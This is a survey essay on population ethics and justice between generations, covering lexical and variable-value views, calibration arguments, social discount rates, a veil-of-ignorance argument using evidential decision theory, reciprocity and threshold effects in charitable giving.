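Average utilitarianism can avoid the original repugnant conclusion but not the version about additions. Suppose ten billion people elsewhere have a welfare of −100. Adding ten billion people at 100 brings the average to 0, while adding two trillion at 1 brings it to about 0.5, so the second addition is better on this view. Francis thinks the least implausible response is to accept the repugnant result. That is a lot to accept, because the result allows the better addition to include terrible lives. But the argument does show that doubting Mere Addition is not enough to avoid repugnance.

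### Lexical views

One way out is to reject the assumption about small steps. On a lexical view, enough of a higher good outweighs any amount of a lower one. Thornley (2022), in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, gives an example in which two numbers describe each life, one for higher goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. The view ranks populations by their total of higher goods and uses the total of lower goods only to break ties. If barely good lives contain no higher goods, no number of them can outweigh one wonderful life. The view is transitive and, unlike average and variable-value views, satisfies separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to how the options compare. According to Thornley, Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson have proved that lexical views also escape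 Arrhenius's later theorems.

Thornley's objection resembles Temkin's row of incomes. It starts with a wonderful life and makes it slightly worse, perhaps by adding one second of pain, then repeats this until the life is barely worth living. If enough lives at each step could always outweigh any number at the step before, transitivity would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. Avoiding that conclusion therefore requires a step at which some number of lives is not worse than any number of the slightly worse lives that come next.

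Separability makes this more extreme. Suppose one life before the step were worse than a million lives after it. Then two would be worse than two million, and so on without limit. To prevent this, a lexical view has to hold that no number of lives after the step is better than even one life before it. If all populations are comparable, that single life is better than any number of lives that differ from it by a second of pain. If some are not, the incomparability is strange, because adding more of the later lives never makes them better than the single earlier one. In ordinary hard choices, a big enough improvement to one option makes it better than the other. A contract for 40 hours a week may be hard to compare with a slightly less well-paid one for 39 hours and 59 minutes, but a large enough rise in pay makes the longer week better.

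Lexicalists can answer that a tiny change in the facts of a life may be a large change in its welfare, if it is the change at which the life stops being meaningful or autonomous. Thornley shows that total utilitarianism faces the same kind of problem at the line between good and bad lives. If we keep adding seconds of pain to a turbulent life whose joys barely outweigh its miseries, at some point one more second makes the life no longer good, and a single life without that second is better than any number of lives with it. Critical-range views try to avoid such a sharp line. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* defines them as views on which adding a life within some range of welfare leaves the new population incomparable with the old one. These views avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions, but they imply that for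 any superb population and any dreadful one, some third population is neither worse than the superb one nor better than the dreadful one.

Baker's *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (2024, printed 2025) asks what lexical views imply when good and bad lives occur together. On the "Rosy View", some number of heavenly lives outweighs any number of barely good lives, but enough barely bad lives are worse than any given number of hellish ones. If barely good lives can also outweigh barely bad ones, then some number of heavenly lives outweighs any number of barely bad lives. It therefore also outweighs any number of hellish lives, which Baker regards as a refutation of the view. A corrigendum by Baker corrects two wording errors and does not change the argument.

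The "Somber View" puts the gap among bad lives only. Enough hellish lives then make a population bad no matter how many heavenly lives it contains. Baker expects the future to contain many hellish lives, so a defender of the Somber View who reasons with expected values should prefer immediate, painless extinction. "Heavy Tails" puts gaps at both ends and avoids both results. Baker finds it the most plausible of the three, though it implies that a population of one heavenly life and ten trillion barely bad ones is not bad.

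Risk makes matters worse for lexical views, because probabilities can change by arbitrarily small steps even if welfare cannot. Thornley's discussion of *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* gives the example of someone who thinks one apple better than any number of oranges, but would still accept a slightly smaller chance of an apple in return for a great many oranges instead of bananas. A lexical view that ranks gambles by the expected amount of higher goods rules out that trade. It would rank avoiding a one-in-a-trillion drop in the chance of one wonderful life above a trillion barely good lives for certain, which is much like denying the continuity axiom.

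A defender's best reply combines Heavy Tails with a threshold. Thornley describes lexical views on which higher goods take priority only when the options differ in them by more than a fixed amount. If we apply that rule to expected amounts, a one-in-a-trillion drop in the chance of a wonderful life falls below the threshold. The two options are then incomparable, and many lexicalists think we may choose either in such cases. This makes the trade permissible but still gives no reason to prefer a trillion good lives.

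The argument about extinction depends heavily on what future lives would be like, because saving 100,000 people today also protects higher goods. If future lives would be as rich in those goods as present ones, a simple lexical view compares the two projects by the same arithmetic as total utilitarianism. But if they would be barely good, the lexical view implies that a trillion of them could not outweigh the people alive today.

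### Small judgements with large consequences

Calibration arguments show what a modest judgement about small cases implies for large ones. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (2023), Nebel and Stefánsson apply such arguments to views that favour equality or the worse off. They modelled their first dilemmas on a result by the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed in 2000 that a modest dislike of small bets can commit an expected utility maximiser to absurd caution about large ones.

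Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so each extra unit of welfare counts for less than the one before. Suppose everyone is equally well off, and a prioritarian thinks it would not be better for half the people to gain 1.1 units while the other half lose 1. If the prioritarian thinks this at every starting level of welfare, the value of an extra unit must fall to at most 10/11 of its previous value with every 2.1 units.

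At that rate of decline, even an infinite gain above the starting level is worth at most ten times as much as the 2.1 units just below it. A loss of 16.8 units covers eight stretches of 2.1 units. Each stretch is worth at least a tenth more than the one above it, so together they are worth at least 11.4 times as much as the top one. So the prioritarian must refuse to let half the people lose 16.8 units, however much the other half would gain.

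Prioritarians can fairly reply that the modest judgement does not hold at every level of welfare, especially among people who are already very well off, but they then have to say where it stops holding. Nebel and Stefánsson argue that a widely held family of egalitarian views faces even more forceful dilemmas. Stefánsson's 2021 Parfit Memorial Lecture, *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, applies the problem to generations. A near-future generation could accept a slight loss to give a far-future one an enormous benefit. Most people would presumably approve, provided the earlier generation remained well off, but prioritarians and egalitarians who agree have to give up some judgements about smaller inequalities.

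In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), Spears and Stefánsson apply the method to views like Ng's. They assume a very weak instance of Mere Addition and plausible figures for the size and welfare of the world's population over time, and find that two leading variable-value views become "nearly totalist".

Ng's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived, and that adding one more, with nine-tenths of the average welfare, would not make things worse. The addition lowers the average slightly, so f(n) has to rise enough to compensate, which requires k to be within about 3.6 × 10^-11 of 1. With k that close to 1, about 12.4 billion lives at a welfare of 1 are enough to match 100 million lives at 100, compared with 10 billion under total utilitarianism. The view still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion for ten billion excellent lives,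 but someone who finds the conclusion repugnant is unlikely to find it acceptable for 100 million.

The same formula can make survival matter much less than it does to a total utilitarian. With k at that limit, adding a trillion future lives at the average welfare to the 100 billion past ones raises the overall value by less than 3%. If the weak judgement must also hold once those trillion people have lived, k has to be even closer to 1, and survival multiplies the value by at least 3.5, compared with 11 under total utilitarianism.

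A different formula is unlikely to solve the problems with variable-value views. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga studied a general class of these views. They proved that, under a mild condition on how the principles behave in the limit, any that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply the Sadistic Conclusion. They also proved that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion conflicts with Mere Addition. These results show that the difficulties Arrhenius found in Ng's theory apply to many other principles, but they do not answer the calibration argument.

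## What the present owes to later generations

Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live still has to decide how much a life in the distant future counts now. Economists usually answer with a discount rate. Philosophers in the social contract tradition ask what people would agree to if they did not know which generation was theirs. The journal has published work on both, including three papers on discounting in its November 2017 issue.

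### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

A discount rate describes how fast the value of a benefit falls as the benefit moves further into the future. At a constant rate r, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys how economists choose the rate. The standard approach uses a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

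r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate on goods, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The term δ is the rate of pure time preference, which is how quickly welfare itself loses weight merely because it comes later.

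People can work out their own η from their judgements about inequality. If you think incomes of £100,000 and £20,000 for two people are equally good overall as incomes of £60,000 and £30,000, you would accept losing three-quarters of the £40,000 taken from the richer person. That implies an η of about 1.2.

Small differences in r matter a great deal over long periods. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much to spend on limiting climate change, and Greaves traces the dispute almost entirely to their discount rates of 1.4% and 5%. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's rate and about $6,700 at Nordhaus's. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney (2017) concluded that a social discount rate is an unhelpful and misleading way to assess climate policy.

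Neither rate should be applied directly to human survival. The term ηg reflects that an extra dollar does less for rich people, but a project that prevents extinction mostly gives people lives, and those lives are better if the people are rich. The standard framework also takes the size of the future population as given. So only δ in the formula bears on the extinction argument.

Welfare 500 years away keeps about 61% of its weight at a δ of 0.1% a year, but only about 0.06% at 1.5%. Suppose a project saves an expected million lives 500 years from now. Those lives count for about 607,000 present lives at the lower rate and about 550 at the higher one. If the alternative is to save 100,000 people today, the project ranks higher only when δ is below about 0.46%.

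Greaves points out that Stern's δ of 0.1% reflected only the chance that humanity will not exist and included no pure time preference. This matters because a project can change the risk of extinction but not how much weight later welfare deserves. If the risk is 0.1% every year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, and permanently halving the risk would double that.

A one-off reduction does much less. Suppose the population stays at eight billion and the yearly risk never falls. A project that cuts the risk by one in a million for this year only adds an expected eight million years of life, or 100,000 lives of 80 years. Even with no pure time preference, that is no better than saving 100,000 people today. The project would be worth more only if the risk fell later or the population grew.

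### Is there a reason to prefer earlier welfare?

The usual argument for a δ of zero is impartiality, since curing a headache does the same amount of good whatever year it is. Greaves also reports an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and would be slightly better off in the next, while everyone else's welfare would stay the same. Living later would be better for Sarah and worse for nobody, but with a positive δ it can count as the worse outcome.

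A positive δ also leads to odd judgements about the past. If it applies to past times too, deaths long ago were worse than deaths now. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their choices. In Greaves's example, Ben discounts future doughnuts by 60% a day but gives past and present doughnuts equal weight. On Monday Ben prefers one doughnut on Tuesday (worth 0.4) to two on Wednesday (worth 0.32). By Wednesday Ben thinks two would have been better, despite having learned nothing new.

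The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive δ, arguing that morality lets people favour those close to them. He also calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, impartiality would require us to save more than two-thirds of our income. Greaves notes that this objection to impartiality is stronger than the similar complaint about giving to the poor, because the future beneficiaries would be richer than we are. But a higher η or faster technical progress would also reduce the required saving. Someone who objects only to excessive saving can therefore keep δ at zero, and has no reason yet to care less about extinction.

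Partiality is harder to dismiss. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) defends a version based on ties between generations, and argues that its apparent limitations largely disappear when the global community as a whole decides. But partiality does not obviously support a constant discount rate. At 1.5% a year, people 500 years away count for about 1/1,800 as much as we do, and people 1,000 years away about one three-millionth as much. It is hard to see why our ties to the second group should be so much weaker, since we will never meet anyone in either group.

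Other economists want a positive δ because without one, an infinite stream of welfare may have no finite sum. Any positive rate solves that problem, even one far too small to affect a practical decision.

Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, asks what economists are committed to when they use δ. In this kind of economics, a function ranks possible states of the world by giving each a number based on everyone's welfare, and δ sets the weight of welfare at different times. Kelleher argues that the standard philosophical account burdens economists with a methodological commitment they need not accept. He concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances, but he also offers an argument that, if sound, would be decisive against its current use in much of the field. His conclusion is too qualified to justify neglecting the far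 future. It removes some objections to a positive δ, but a defender would still have to show why δ should be above 0.46% rather than below it.

In *Indexical utility*, Spohn (2024) offers a new argument about the shape of discounting. Economists usually favour an exponential shape, in which each year of delay reduces value by the same proportion. The standard argument is that any other shape can make people reverse their plans merely because time has passed. Spohn starts instead from the difference between "$100 in a week" and "$100 on 8 November". The two are worth the same to someone who knows that today is 1 November, but their values can differ for someone who has lost track of the date.

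Suppose that $100 is worth 10 units to me today, 9 tomorrow and 8.5 the day after, so that its value falls by 10% and then by about 5.6%. Suppose also that I think a certain date is equally likely to be today or tomorrow. Then $100 on that date is worth 9.5 to me, and $100 on the following date is worth 8.75, a fall of about 7.9%. Spohn assumes that the fall from one date to the next should be one I would accept if I knew what day it was. But 7.9% is neither 10% nor 5.6%. The assumption can be satisfied only if the two daily falls are equal, which makes discounting exponential.

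Spohn is unsure how much this adds to the older arguments, since hardly anyone makes economic plans without knowing the date. The argument also concerns one person's preferences about their own benefits, so someone could accept it without discounting other people's welfare. Spohn concludes that value declines at a constant rate, but a rate of zero would satisfy the same equations. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, even derives the exponential shape from premises suggested by neutrality between times.

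The shape of the discount function matters if δ is positive. A weight of 1/(1 + 0.015t) also falls at 1.5% a year at first, but 500 years from now it is still about 12%. The million expected lives would then count for about 118,000, slightly more than the 100,000 people we could save today. With exponential discounting at the same initial rate, they would count for only about 550.

Uncertainty about the discount rate increases the weight given to later generations. Greaves reports the economist Martin Weitzman's claim that someone unsure of the right rate should average the weights that the possible rates produce. If we are evenly split between 0.1% and 1.5%, the average weight after 500 years is about 30%, equivalent to a constant rate of 0.24%. Weitzman was discussing goods, and averaging across ethical views is more controversial than averaging across forecasts. But if the method is right,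 a person would have to be fairly sure of a high δ to justify ignoring people five centuries away.

### Choosing principles without knowing one's generation

Discounting treats justice between generations as a problem of how to weigh each generation's welfare. The philosopher John Rawls approached it through a social contract. On this view, just principles are those that rational, self-interested people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society.

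Rawls assumed that the choosers know they are contemporaries but not which generation they belong to. They then have no reason to save, because earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and either way they do best by consuming everything. Rawls first dealt with this by assuming that the choosers care about their descendants. Later, following the philosopher Jane English, he asked them to choose a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed.

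Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, find this requirement ad hoc and unclear. People who are glad to be alive might want their ancestors to have saved in exactly the way that led to their birth, however peculiar it was, but their wanting this would not make that way of saving just.

They think there is an even more serious problem. Suppose the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, with a welfare of 5, or save and have a welfare of 1, in which case a second generation will exist with a welfare of 13. The choosers can reason as follows:

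1. Nobody can choose to bring it about that they themselves never exist.
2. Whether the second generation exists depends on our choice.
3. Our own existence does not, so we must be the first generation.
4. We should therefore save nothing and leave no descendants, since 5 is better than 1.

Gustafsson and Mogensen point out that the veil hides only facts that would distinguish some existing people from others. If the choosers save nothing, everyone who ever lives belongs to the first generation, so the veil doesn't hide that fact. This answers the objection that the veil should keep people from working out who they are.

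Their solution depends on the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory, which Mogensen illustrated with Newcomb's problem in a talk, *The good news about just saving*. A very reliable predictor offers you a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both or only the closed one, which contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the option you would most like to learn that you will choose. If you are sure the predictor is right, that means taking only the closed box.

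Let each k be a complete hypothesis about what every available act would cause. Causal decision theory ranks each act a by Σ P(k)u(k and a), and evidential decision theory by Σ P(k | a)u(k and a), where P is probability and u is utility. The formulas differ only in that the evidential one uses the probability of each hypothesis given the act.

Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that choosers behind the veil of ignorance should follow evidential decision theory and treat their agreement only as evidence of which principles govern society. They also assume that every generation complies with the principles chosen. Agreeing to save is then good evidence that earlier generations saved, so the choosers have a selfish reason to agree.

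This also blocks the inference in the list above, because the choice no longer causes anyone to exist. The choosers cannot rescue the inference by saying that their choice is evidence about whether the second generation exists but not about whether they themselves exist. That would be like reasoning that the masked man is not my father because I know who my father is and do not know who the masked man is. If the choosers agree to save, they may turn out to be in the second generation. If the generations are equal in size, their expected welfare from saving is (1 + 13)/2 = 7, which is better than 5.

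The solution is neat and makes good sense of what English seems to have meant. But it relies on an unusual picture of an agreement, in which the parties do not think they are settling anything. If they also followed causal decision theory, they would not care which principle they chose.

### Why the choosers favour the average

Now suppose that if the first generation saves, there is only an even chance that the second will exist. Not saving is still worth 5, but the value of saving depends on how likely each chooser is to be in each generation.

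| What the choosers assume | Value of saving | Resulting principle |
|---|---|---|
| They are equally likely to be in either generation, however improbable the second is | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Conditional ex ante average utilitarianism |
| They are equally likely to be in the first generation with a successor, in the second, or in the first without a successor | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | Veiled average utilitarianism |
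| Each outcome has its normal probability, and within an outcome they are equally likely to be in any generation | ((1 + 13)/2 + 1)/2 = 4 | Ex post average utilitarianism |

The conditional principle gives every possible future life, however improbable, the same weight as a certain one. Gustafsson and Mogensen call the result an extreme form of longtermism. It is also strange, because all that matters is which lives remain possible, so making a good future more probable has no value in itself.

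They reject this principle because it can lead people to follow a plan that is worse for everyone. Suppose the first generation can choose an option that leaves no successors and gives it a welfare of 2 or 10, depending on a coin toss. If it declines, one result of the toss gives it 11. The other lets it choose between 3 with no successors and 7 with a second generation at 1. The principle would then favour having the second generation, since the average of 7 and 1 is 4. The first generation's expected welfare from declining is therefore 9, and averaging this with the second generation's 1 gives declining a value of 5. The original option is worth 6, so the principle favours it. But if the first generation declined and then had no successors, it would get 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10.

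Veiled average utilitarianism, which divides expected total welfare by expected population size, fails a similar test. Ex post average utilitarianism, which ranks options by the expected value of average welfare, passes because it values declining at (4 + 11)/2 = 7.5. But it can still select an option on which each generation has lower expected welfare, given that it exists. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that this would trouble the choosers only if they were equally likely to be in each generation, whatever they chose.

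They conclude that only the ex post principle is plausible among the three. Their argument does not rule out principles they did not consider, and it assumes that the choosers maximise expected utility. A maximin chooser, who cares only about the worst-off position, would refuse to save, since saving leaves the first generation with 1 instead of 5.

On the ex post principle, as on other forms of average utilitarianism, humanity's survival is good only if later lives would be better on average than earlier ones. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived with a welfare of 50 each, that a trillion more will very probably live, and that saving 100,000 people now would give each of them 25 more units. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would raise expected average welfare more than saving those people only if future lives had an average welfare above about 52.5. If that average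 were 60, cutting the risk would be about four times as good as saving the 100,000.

It seems odd that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians should affect whether our descendants ought to exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that ethical intuitions of this kind would not move self-interested choosers, but they accept that the same objections may count against the whole contractualist approach. It seems better to treat them as objections to that approach, because the argument shows what self-interested choosers would want, and a reader who finds the result implausible can doubt that justice is whatever they would want.

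### What future people can do for us

Another tradition bases justice on reciprocity: people owe something to those who benefit them. This is hard to apply to future generations, who cannot pay us back. In *Why we need future generations*, Corvino (2022, printed in 2023) answers that they already benefit us. People maintain factories and invest for the long term because they expect others to go on working and buying after them. If nobody expected successors, the present economy would suffer. Corvino infers that people living now have a reason to guarantee future generations enough to live on, a principle called transgenerational sufficiency. Future people also give meaning to much of what we do, but Corvino does not think this alone can support strong duties of reciprocity.

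In *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, Wiseman (2025) considers two theories of justice as reciprocity, one based on self-interest and the other on fairness. He argues that Corvino's relation between generations is not the relation either theory requires, and that a contract between generations would not include transgenerational sufficiency under either theory.

Some of Wiseman's doubt is reasonable, because we benefit from expecting that future people will exist and work, and a false expectation would help us just as much while we believed it. Corvino's argument is also weaker for the distant future. An investor may lose money on news that humanity will die out in 30 years, but would lose hardly any on news that it will die out in 500. Reciprocity of this kind could justify protecting our near successors, but it gives us much less reason to care about the trillion people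 who might come later.

### Spending a little on a large problem

A particular donation may not help future people, even if we owe them a great deal. Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer raised this problem in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (2023). Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the money they give, and often compare charities by how much good one more donation would do. Côté and Steuwer sympathise with the aim, but object that the usual methods assume a charity's benefits vary continuously with the size of its work, when often they do not. For instance, a half-built bridge does not provide half the benefit of a finished one.

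Suppose a programme costs $100 million and cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, but achieves nothing until it is fully funded. Suppose also that extinction would prevent a trillion people from existing. If other donors are going to stop at $40 million, another $1 million saves nobody, even though the fully funded programme would save an expected 10,000 lives per $1 million.

The best answer is that donors rarely know how much the others will give. If the others' total is equally likely to be any whole number of millions of dollars from 0 to 99, a donor who gives $1 million has a 1% chance of completing the programme. The expected benefit is again 10,000 lives, so the simple calculation was right.

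This works only if the donor's uncertainty is spread fairly evenly. Suppose the same $1 million could save 1,000 people today for certain. The programme is then the better choice only if the chance of completing it is above one in 1,000, and a donor who knows it is unpopular may think the chance is much lower. The donor would also be multiplying one small probability by another, so the case for giving depends even more on trusting expected value when the odds are tiny.

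A funder who can pay the whole $100 million avoids the problem. Smaller donors could pledge money on condition that others give enough to cover the rest. Comparing donations at the margin works well enough for projects whose benefits grow steadily, such as a survey that finds more dangerous asteroids with every year of observation, but it works badly for a treaty that protects nobody until almost every country has signed.
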